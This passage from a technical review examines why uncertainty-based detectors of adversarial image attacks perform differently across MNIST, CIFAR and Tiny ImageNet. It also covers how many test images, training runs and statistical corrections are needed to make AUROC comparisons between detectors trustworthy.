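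Rejecting a misclassified clean image is useful if the system only has to avoid wrong answers, but it is a false alarm if the system has to detect attacks. In the 2021 benchmark, SFAD rejected clean Tiny ImageNet images more often than white-box PGD images, so it might be more useful for catching mistakes than for catching that attack.

### How far an attack can move an image

An attack that changes each of n pixel values by at most ε moves the image by a Euclidean distance of at most

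√(ε² + ε² + … + ε²) = ε√n

An MNIST image has 784 pixel values, and an attack is usually allowed to change each one by up to 0.3, so the largest Euclidean distance between an adversarial example and the original image is 0.3 × √784 = 8.4. The table compares this distance with those for the other datasets. Its last column divides each distance by √(n/6), the typical distance between two images of uniform random noise with n pixel values.

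| Dataset | Pixel values | Budget per value | Largest Euclidean change | Share of the distance between noise images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 8.4 | 73% |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.7 | 8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.7 | 8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 8/255 | 3.5 | 8% |

An attack on MNIST can therefore move an image almost five times as far as an attack on CIFAR-10, even though MNIST images have a quarter as many dimensions. The actual distance is usually shorter than the maximum of 8.4, because most pixels are already close to 0 or 1 and can't go beyond those values. If half the pixels can't change for this reason, the distance is 5.9.

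Under the off-surface hypothesis, a larger perturbation should move an image farther from the training data and make it easier to detect. But a larger perturbation budget also gives an attacker more ways to evade detection. BATer detected adversarial examples less well on MNIST than on CIFAR-10 when the attack also targeted the detector.

Once an attacker has changed the prediction, it can use the remaining budget to make the wrong prediction confident. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, fooling a classifier without a detector took an average distance of 2.05 on MNIST and 0.169 on CIFAR-10. The usual budgets allow about four times that distance on MNIST and ten times on CIFAR-10. The comparison is rough, because that attack minimised Euclidean distance while the usual budgets limit the change to each pixel. Still, it suggests that PGD has more budget to spare on CIFAR-10,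 so a photograph may move a shorter distance than a digit and still end up deeper inside the wrong class.

Different perturbation budgets don't fully explain the gap between datasets. In 2020, Kopetzki and colleagues let attacks move MNIST images only twice as far in Euclidean distance as CIFAR-10 images, and their Dirichlet-based networks still detected PGD attacks better on MNIST.

### Tiny ImageNet at half its normal size

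Schweighofer and colleagues shrank Tiny ImageNet to 32 × 32 pixels to match their other datasets. This reduces computation and allows the same network design for every dataset, but it removes three quarters of the pixels. The resized dataset still has 200 classes and 500 training images per class, so it remains a good test of how well a method handles many classes, but it no longer tests whether the method works on images larger than CIFAR's.

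Shrinking Tiny ImageNet images from 64×64 to 32×32 pixels removes fine detail, which may make similar objects harder to tell apart and raise uncertainty about clean images. It also reduces the largest Euclidean change an attacker can make, from 3.5 to 1.7 when each pixel value can change by at most 8/255. By the 2014 formula of Goodfellow and colleagues, a unit that takes every pixel value as input can shift by about 386 times its average weight magnitude at full size and by 96 times at half size. The real difference is probably smaller, because units with more inputs usually have smaller weights.

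Results on resized Tiny ImageNet therefore can't be compared directly with results at the original size, such as those from the 2021 benchmark. They also can't show whether Louizos and Welling were right to blame dimensionality, because the resized images have the same number of dimensions as CIFAR-10's.

### More classes change the scale of the score

Because maximum entropy rises from 2.30 with ten classes to 5.30 with 200, a threshold chosen on CIFAR-10 has a different meaning on Tiny ImageNet, even for predictions that look equally confident. Consider a prediction that gives its top class 90% and divides the remaining 10% equally among the others:

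| Classes | Maximum entropy | Entropy of the prediction | Entropy divided by the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| 200 | 5.30 | 0.85 | 0.16 |

A threshold of 0.7 would accept this prediction with ten classes and reject it with 200. Schweighofer and colleagues divide entropy by its maximum when they plot several datasets together, which puts every score between 0 and 1. As the last column shows, this overcorrects for predictions like this one, so thresholds still don't transfer between datasets. It is safer to choose a threshold for each dataset from its own clean images.

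Neither problem affects AUROC within one dataset, so a lower AUROC on Tiny ImageNet needs some other explanation.

The number of sampled models also limits mutual information. For an ensemble of five networks, the limit is 1.61 nats, which is 70% of the maximum entropy on CIFAR-10 but only 30% on Tiny ImageNet. An ensemble that can express every possible disagreement among ten classes may therefore be too small for 200.

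### Similar classes and few examples of each

When a dataset has more classes, an image is more likely to resemble images from another class, such as a different breed of dog. *SafetyNet* (2017) tested a detector based on internal features on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet with 1,000 classes. The DeepFool attack produced undetected adversarial images more easily when there were more classes, probably because it could exploit small local errors without causing unusual activity inside the network. The attack became much weaker when it had to change the label to one outside the original image's five most probable classes. This suggests that the similarity of the classes matters as well as their number.

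CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet also have only 500 training images per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) measured the effect of training set size on AFHQ, a dataset of animal faces, in a setting where the true class probabilities were known. A ResNet-18's epistemic error, the KL divergence between its predictions and those probabilities, fell from 0.160 with 100 training images to 0.026 with 40,000.

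On average, ten times as much data roughly halved the ResNet's error. If the same rule applied to images per class, moving from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 would roughly double the error. A good uncertainty estimate should then also be higher on clean images, which would make attacks harder to detect. But a vision transformer trained from scratch improved only from 0.131 to 0.117 over the same range, so the effect's size depends on the type of network.

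Detectors that model internal features must also learn what is normal from the same few images. A ResNet-18 describes each image with 512 features, whose covariance matrix has 131,328 distinct entries. Five hundred images are too few to determine this matrix for a single class. The Mahalanobis method reduces the problem by using one matrix for all classes.

A result in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) fits this explanation. The paper's statistical detector matched or beat earlier methods against FGSM and BIM on CIFAR-10, but it did worse than the Mahalanobis method against DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-100. The paper suggests that its covariance estimates became unstable with many dimensions and classes. However, the attacks also differed between the two datasets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the dataset.

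*New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (2023) also describes a feature-based detector that worked better on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100. It attributes the difference to poorer features learned by the classifier, whose accuracy was about 20% lower on CIFAR-100. Detectors that generate images also have trouble with many classes. Wang and colleagues noted in 2022 that their class-conditional generative network became harder to train as the number of classes grew, and more likely to collapse into producing only a few kinds of image.

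In 2025, Schweighofer and colleagues compared deep ensembles, MC dropout and the last-layer Laplace approximation as ways of sampling models. The three gave similar amounts of uncertainty on CIFAR-10 and SVHN but very different amounts on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, where ensembles gave very low uncertainty for many more images. On those two datasets, the Laplace samples were less accurate, and averaging them didn't improve on the original network. One possible reason is that the last layer grows with the number of classes. In a ResNet-18 it has 5,130 weights for ten classes and 102,600 for 200, slightly more than the number of training images in Tiny ImageNet. A comparison of sampling methods on CIFAR-10 may therefore not be a good guide to how they would rank with 200 classes.

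### Larger networks disagree less

Harder datasets usually need larger networks, so comparing datasets often means comparing network sizes too. In the 2020 study by Zhang and colleagues, the MNIST network had 268 units and the ImageNet network had 38,904.

Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, trained ensembles and dropout networks of four sizes, from 4 million to 41 million parameters, on each of two datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. As the networks grew, expected entropy and mutual information both fell, but mutual information fell faster, so its share of predictive entropy dropped to about 20% in the largest networks. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, had already found lower mutual information in wider MNIST networks whose accuracy stayed the same.

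Kirsch suggests that a large network behaves like an average of many smaller ones. Averages vary less than the things they average, so several large networks would agree more than several small ones. Kirsch illustrated this by dividing 24 CIFAR-10 networks into groups, averaging the predictions within each group and using mutual information to measure the disagreement between groups. On pictures of house numbers, mutual information fell sharply as the groups grew, and AUROC for recognising those pictures slowly declined. Kirsch notes that the results for wide networks could have other explanations.

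Part of the decline follows from the formula for mutual information. Suppose four of five networks are completely certain of one class, while the fifth gives a small probability s to another class. Predictive entropy is then h(s/5) and expected entropy is h(s)/5, where h(s) is the entropy of the pair (1 − s, s). The share due to mutual information is

1 − h(s) / (5 h(s/5))

This share is 34% when s is 10%, 22% when s is 1% and 17% when s is 0.1%. Christensen and colleagues prove for two classes, and conjecture for more, that this is the largest share any five predictions with the same predictive entropy can have. So the epistemic share has to fall as networks become more confident, regardless of what they have learned about the image. More networks raise the limit, to 29% for ten networks when s is 1%.

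The evidence is mixed on whether this harms detection. In the 2026 experiments, larger networks were better at detecting images from unfamiliar classes, and Kirsch's wider MNIST networks were slightly better at detecting images of clothing. AUROC can rise even when uncertainty scores shrink, because it depends only on their order. However, *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (Fellaji and Pennerath, 2024) reported that the loss of epistemic uncertainty harmed the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Christensen and colleagues didn't test adversarial images, so the effect of network size on detecting attacks remains open.

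A lower estimate of epistemic uncertainty also doesn't necessarily mean that the true uncertainty is lower. In an experiment in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026), the mutual information of an ensemble fell to about a thousandth of its initial value during training, while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed constant. The results were more favourable in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), where disagreement fell as the language models grew, but the epistemic error that the ensembles missed fell faster. The ensembles therefore captured a growing share of the total epistemic error, though image classifiers may behave differently.

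Network size also limits which methods researchers can test. Feng and colleagues could run Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the most exact method, only on a small network. Izmailov and colleagues used it on a larger CIFAR-10 network in 2021, but their samples may not cover the whole posterior. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) found that accuracy on some kinds of corrupted image differed by up to 8% between the three chains, much more than within a chain. Those samples are available, so researchers could test how well they detect attacks on CIFAR-10 without repeating the training.

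### What small datasets are good for

Small datasets such as MNIST let researchers run experiments that would take too much computation with a large network on Tiny ImageNet. In one such experiment, Feng and colleagues tested whether Bayesian detectors fail only because dropout and variational inference are crude approximations. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a more accurate approximation, did better than either but was still a weak detector under attack.

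When training takes little compute, experiments can also be repeated to check whether a difference between methods is larger than the variation between training runs. Schweighofer and colleagues trained 50 networks for each dataset, in five ensembles of ten. For active learning, which uses the uncertainty score to choose the next images to label and requires repeated retraining, they switched to a small network on MNIST and FashionMNIST. Mutual information was among the best scores on MNIST, but predictive entropy and expected entropy both beat it on FashionMNIST. The two datasets have the same image size and number of classes, so testing on both can show whether a conclusion depends on the images being digits.

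In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found that uncertainty changes predictably with model and dataset size in both vision and language tasks. Researchers may therefore be able to measure uncertainty at several small sizes and extrapolate to larger ones. Attack detection may not follow the same curve, because it depends on both the normal level of uncertainty and how that level changes under attack.

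To find out why a detector fails on larger datasets, researchers can change one property at a time:

| Comparison | Main difference |
|---|---|
| MNIST with budgets of 0.3 and 8/255 | perturbation budget |
| Tiny ImageNet at 64 × 64 and 32 × 32 pixels | image size |
| CIFAR-10 with 5,000 and 500 training images per class | amount of training data |
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, both with 500 training images per class | number and similarity of classes |
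| CIFAR-10 with a small and a large network | network size |

*Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), a software library for uncertainty methods, includes MNIST, both CIFAR datasets and Tiny ImageNet, so these comparisons need little new code. Each comparison should also report clean accuracy, because using smaller images or less training data will cause more errors on clean images too.

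## How many test images does a comparison need?

The number of images needed depends mostly on how far apart the detectors' scores are. If one detector has an AUROC of 0.90 and each detector is tested on separate images, about 400 clean and 400 adversarial images per detector are usually enough to distinguish it from a detector at 0.85. Distinguishing it from one at 0.89 takes more than 8,000 of each, and several published differences are 0.01 or smaller. Adding test images also doesn't show how much retraining the network would change a score.

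### The margin of error of an AUROC

A different sample of test images would give a slightly different AUROC. In 1982 James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a formula for the standard error, the typical size of that variation:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n_a − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n_c − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n_a n_c)

A is the AUROC, and n_a and n_c are the numbers of adversarial and clean images. Q₁ is the probability that two random adversarial images both score higher than a random clean image, and Q₂ is the probability that a random adversarial image scores higher than two random clean ones. When only A is known, Hanley and McNeil use the approximations Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A).

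For an AUROC of 0.90, Q₁ is 0.818 and Q₂ is 0.853. With 100 images of each kind, the top of the fraction is 0.09 + 0.81 + 4.22 = 5.12. Dividing by 10,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0226, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives the 95% margin.

| Images of each kind | Standard error | 95% margin | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0226 | 0.044 | 0.856–0.944 |
| 500 | 0.0101 | 0.020 | 0.880–0.920 |
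| 10,000 | 0.0023 | 0.004 | 0.896–0.904 |

Halving the margin takes about four times as many images in both the adversarial and clean groups. With 100 adversarial images and 10,000 clean ones, the margin is still 0.041.

### Gaps that would vanish

A comparison has two uncertain scores, so its margin is larger than either one's:

margin of the difference = 1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

The table applies this to five gaps between detectors. Three come from the 2020 study by Zhang and colleagues, who compared several dropout scores, and the other two from studies described earlier. The variation ratio, unlike dropout disagreement, ignores the ordinary network's prediction.

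| Comparison | AUROCs | Gap | Margin, 100 of each | Margin, 500 of each | Margin, 10,000 of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG and MC dropout, PGD, CIFAR-10 | 0.738, 0.365 | 0.373 | 0.103 | 0.046 | 0.010 |
| Dropout disagreement and variation ratio, Carlini–Wagner, CIFAR-10 | 0.983, 0.859 | 0.124 | 0.056 | 0.025 | 0.006 |
| Predictive entropy and mutual information, FGSM, MNIST | 0.901, 0.874 | 0.027 | 0.066 | 0.030 | 0.007 |
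| BATer and a logit detector, PGD, CIFAR-10 | 0.971, 0.963 | 0.008 | 0.036 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| Mutual information and predictive entropy, Carlini–Wagner, CIFAR-10 | 0.846, 0.839 | 0.007 | 0.078 | 0.035 | 0.008 |

The first two gaps would be clear with only 100 images of each kind. The next two would fall within the margin of error with 500 of each, and the last falls within it even with 10,000. That last gap is the largest between entropy and mutual information in Zhang and colleagues' eight CIFAR-10 tests. Mutual information did better in five and entropy in three, so those tests give no good reason to prefer either.

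### Low false positive rates

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5 of 500 clean images. The measured false positive rate is 1%, but the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%. Over a million clean images, that range corresponds to roughly 3,000 to 23,000 false alarms. Even a detector that flags none of the 500 could have a true rate of 0.7%.

The detection rate is also uncertain, because a threshold that flags 1% of 500 clean images depends on the scores of the five or six most suspicious ones. With 10,000 clean images and 100 false alarms, the interval for the false-alarm rate narrows to between 0.8% and 1.2%. Measuring a rate of 0.1% with the same relative precision would require about 100,000 clean images, far more than the test sets of MNIST, CIFAR or Tiny ImageNet contain.

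A larger sample doesn't correct a threshold that is wrong for reasons other than sampling error. In their 2021 benchmark, Aldahdooh and colleagues set MagNet's threshold on 5,000 held-out training images, aiming to flag 5% of clean CIFAR-10 images. Sampling error should have moved the result by no more than about 0.6 percentage points, but MagNet flagged only 0.8% of the test images. SFAD flagged 16.4% of clean Tiny ImageNet images, against a target of 10%.

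### Why discarded images matter

Researchers often discard failed attacks, which can leave far fewer images than the dataset contains. In the 2021 benchmark, FGSM with a budget of 32/255 reduced accuracy on MNIST from 98.7% to 77.0%, so it caused new errors on only about 2,200 of the 10,000 test images. BIM with twice the budget caused misclassification on every image.

Two of the eight detectors, LID and the combination of dropout and density, used 70% of the test data for training and 30% for testing. Rotating and shifting Tiny ImageNet images fooled the classifier on roughly 1,300 of them, which leaves about 380 for testing these two detectors. LID caught 74% of those, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Aldahdooh and colleagues also generated only 1,000 images per dataset for the attack that alters a few pixels, and 1,500 for JSMA on Tiny ImageNet.

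Discarding clean images that the network misclassifies shrinks the sample further. At 65% accuracy, about 6,500 of the 10,000 Tiny ImageNet validation images remain. Without a paired test, 6,500 images are too few to reliably detect a difference of 0.01 between AUROCs near 0.90.

Comparisons are even harder when each method has its own network, because an attack fools different networks on different images. In the 2022 comparison by Penrod and colleagues, MC dropout classified 90.4% of attacked MNIST images correctly and SWAG 37.8%. If the test used all 10,000 images, discarding the correct predictions would leave about 960 images for MC dropout and 6,220 for SWAG. MC dropout's margin of error would be more than twice as wide as SWAG's. The images left for MC dropout would also be those on which it was easiest to fool, so their uncertainty scores might not be typical.

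One remedy is to compare methods only on images where the attack fooled every network. Every method is then tested on the same original images, but at most 960 would remain in this example, and these might also be unusual. A study can avoid this selection by counting how many of all attempted attacks both changed the prediction and escaped detection.

### An image and its altered copy

The Hanley–McNeil formula assumes that the clean and adversarial images are independent samples. In most tests they aren't, because each adversarial image is an altered copy of a clean one. For example, an ambiguous photograph may have high uncertainty both before and after an attack.

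A paired calculation treats each original and its copy as one unit. For original image i, let D_i be the share of adversarial images that score higher than its clean version, and let U_i be the share of clean images that score lower than its altered version. Averaged over all n originals, each of these equals the AUROC. The standard error is then approximately

SE ≈ standard deviation of (D_i + U_i) / √n

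If an ambiguous photograph has high scores in both versions, its D_i is low and its U_i is high, so the two partly cancel and the Hanley–McNeil margin is too wide. The margin can also be too narrow, for example if an attack lowers uncertainty most on the images that started with the highest uncertainty.

A bootstrap achieves the same thing by resampling:

1. Draw n original images at random, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
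2. For each one drawn, include the clean version and every altered copy.
3. Recalculate the AUROC of every detector, and the differences between detectors.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times, and take the middle 95% of each difference as its interval.

Resampling all copies of an image together matters most when a study uses several attacks. Zhang and colleagues made 36,000 adversarial images for each network by applying four attacks to the same 9,000 originals. A bootstrap that resampled the 36,000 images individually would give intervals that were too narrow, because it would treat four versions of one original as unrelated images.

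Pairing also helps when two detectors score the same images, because a hard image tends to lower both AUROCs. For example, the AUROCs of mutual information and entropy differ by 0.007, and the unpaired margin with 9,000 images of each kind is 0.008. If the errors of the two AUROCs had a correlation of 0.9, the paired margin would be 0.003, and the difference would be real, though still very small. The published AUROCs aren't enough to calculate this correlation, so researchers would need to release the scores of every image.

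For detection rates at a fixed threshold, McNemar's test does the same job by considering only the images on which two detectors disagree. Suppose that detector A catches 400 of 500 attacks and detector B catches 415:

| Caught only by A | Caught only by B | Probability of so uneven a split by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 0.4% |
| 40 | 55 | about 15% |

The detection rates are 80% and 83% in both rows, but only the first row gives good evidence that B is better.

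### Variation between training runs

All these margins apply to one trained network. If someone trains it again from a different random start, the score may change even on the same test images. Suppose AUROC varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.02. A test of one network with 10,000 images of each kind then has a margin of about 0.04 as a guide to the method, ten times the sampling margin. More images would hardly reduce it. Averaging several runs does, to about 0.05 with three runs and 0.025 with five. (The figure for three is larger than for one because the researcher now has to estimate the standard deviation from only three results.)

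Feng and colleagues give a spread for each of their 2024 results, and one is very large. They tested whether a function-space network for MNIST could recognise pictures of clothing that an FGSM attack had altered to look less uncertain. Its average selective accuracy was 60.0% ± 11.8. With thousands of test images, sampling should change this score by only a point or two, so most of the spread must come from differences between runs. MC dropout scored lower, at 55.2% ± 0.04, but the 4.8-point gap is well within the function-space network's spread.

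The network's design can matter even more. When Feng and colleagues replaced the small MNIST network with a ResNet-18, the function-space method's accuracy under FGSM fell from 42% to 6%. Training a single design repeatedly would not have shown this drop.

Schweighofer and colleagues ran their 2025 experiments five times. They also tested two other network designs on recognising images from other datasets. Predictive entropy was the best measure for this task with ResNet-18, but expected entropy was best with the other two. They reported the attack results only for ResNet-18, so the five runs don't show whether the ranking of measures under FGSM and PGD holds for other designs.

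Repeated runs can also establish differences too small to matter. In that study, the ensemble's average accuracy on the clean images left after rejecting uncertain ones was 90.23% ± 0.05 with predictive entropy and 90.07% ± 0.06 with mutual information. The difference is probably real, but it amounts to one extra error in about 600 images.

### Seventy-two results

Testing six methods against four attacks on three datasets gives 72 results, which form 12 contests, one for each attack on each dataset. Suppose the six methods are equally good and the contests are independent. Each method should win two contests on average, but there is a 66% chance that at least one of them wins four or more. A paper could then call that method the most consistent of the six, although it had only been lucky.

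Close scores are misleading in the same way. If six methods all have a true AUROC of 0.90, and each is tested on its own 500 clean and 500 adversarial images, the highest measured score will be 0.026 above the lowest on average.

Significance tests don't solve this unless they allow for the number of comparisons. Six methods form 15 pairs, so the 12 contests contain 180 comparisons. At the usual 5% level, about nine of them would appear significant even if all the methods were equally good. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Here it would widen the margin of a difference from 1.96 standard errors to about 3.6, or from 0.028 to 0.052 with 500 images of each kind. Another option is to choose one main comparison before the experiment, which keeps the narrower margin, and treat the rest as exploratory.

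Three datasets are also a small sample of the tasks where someone might use a detector. If two methods are equally good overall, the chance that the same one wins on all three datasets is one in four. The chance that one method wins on every dataset drops below 5% only with six or more datasets.

The 2021 benchmark reports 144 detection rates for white-box attacks on CIFAR-10, one for each pairing of eight detectors and 18 attacks. NIC came first against ten of the attacks, and four other detectors each came first at least once. NIC's lead is too consistent to be luck, though ten of the 18 attacks were versions of BIM or PGD and so were not independent tests.

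One of the closest comparisons was on a PGD attack with a small Euclidean budget, where feature squeezing detected 73.6% and NIC 72.2%. With roughly 7,500 successful attacks, the sampling margin is about as large as this gap. But feature squeezing flagged only half as many clean images as NIC, which matters more than the gap in detection.

### Ceilings and floors

On MNIST, many scores are too close to perfect to show which method is better. In the 2021 benchmark, NIC, MagNet and the detector based on image statistics all caught 100% of FGSM images with a budget of 64/255. They differed only in how many clean digits they flagged, with NIC flagging 10.1%, MagNet 0.2% and the image-statistics detector none.

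A detector that catches all 1,000 attacks in a test might still miss up to 0.4% of attacks in general. The Hanley–McNeil margin becomes unreliable when the AUROC is near 1. For an AUROC of 0.99 with 100 images of each kind, it gives an impossible upper limit of 1.004, so a bootstrap is the better choice. If two detectors have AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.999, it takes nearly 6,000 images of each kind just to shrink the margin to the size of the gap between them.

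Mild attacks can also push detection scores close to the maximum on photographs. When Zhang and colleagues used the confidence gap between the top two classes to detect DeepFool images, AUROC was 0.994 on MNIST and 0.998 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.794 on ImageNet, a weakness that tests on the two smaller datasets did not reveal.

When Feng and colleagues attacked images of house numbers, the three Bayesian methods for CIFAR-10 scored 15.31%, 15.33% and 15.24%, with spreads of at most 0.01. By the usual tests, the third method was reliably worse than the other two, but all three had failed almost completely. A test with a smaller perturbation budget would be more informative because it would show which method fails first.

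### Which rankings hold up

The table gives the sample sizes and error bars for the studies that compared the most methods.

| Study | Test images | Training runs | Error bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldahdooh and colleagues | up to 10,000 per dataset (26,032 for SVHN), minus failed attacks; 30% of these for two detectors | one classifier per dataset | none |
| Zhang and colleagues | 9,000 clean and 9,000 per attack | one of each network | none |
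| Feng and colleagues | equal numbers of clean and adversarial images | repeated | yes |
| Schweighofer and colleagues | correctly classified clean images and successful attacks | five, with ten networks each | standard deviation over runs |
| Penrod and colleagues | number not given | number not given for MNIST | none |

The best-supported ranking is that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did better than the other three Bayesian methods under PGD. It scored 63.2% ± 0.7 on MNIST, compared with 38.8% ± 2.7 for the next best method. On FashionMNIST it led by 16 points, with spreads below one point. The order of the other three is much less certain. They scored between 30.7% and 31.9% on FashionMNIST under PGD, and they tied on CIFAR-10, with 19.7% ± 0.2, 19.9% ± 1.5 and 20.1% ± 0.3, when the attack also targeted uncertainty.

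In the 2020 results, dropout disagreement beat the ordinary variation ratio by 0.03 to 0.12 in all 12 tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Those gaps are far larger than sampling error could explain. On ImageNet its lead was at most 0.024. However, each network was trained only once, and the attacks were mild.

The 2021 benchmark supports its largest differences, such as NIC's average detection rate of 78.7% on CIFAR-10 compared with 10.1% for MagNet. It isn't enough to rank SFAD, the image-statistics detector and the dropout-and-density detector, which averaged 51.7%, 47.9% and 46.3%, because training a second classifier could change their order.

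In the 2022 comparison, MC dropout had 90.4% accuracy under attack and the Bayesian network had 90.2%, a difference that could be sampling error even if the test used all 10,000 digits. The same is true of the difference between the deep ensemble, at 85.9%, and SNGP, at 85.5%. DUQ's lead of nearly six points over SWAG is too large to be sampling error, but the attack also changed SWAG's images more.
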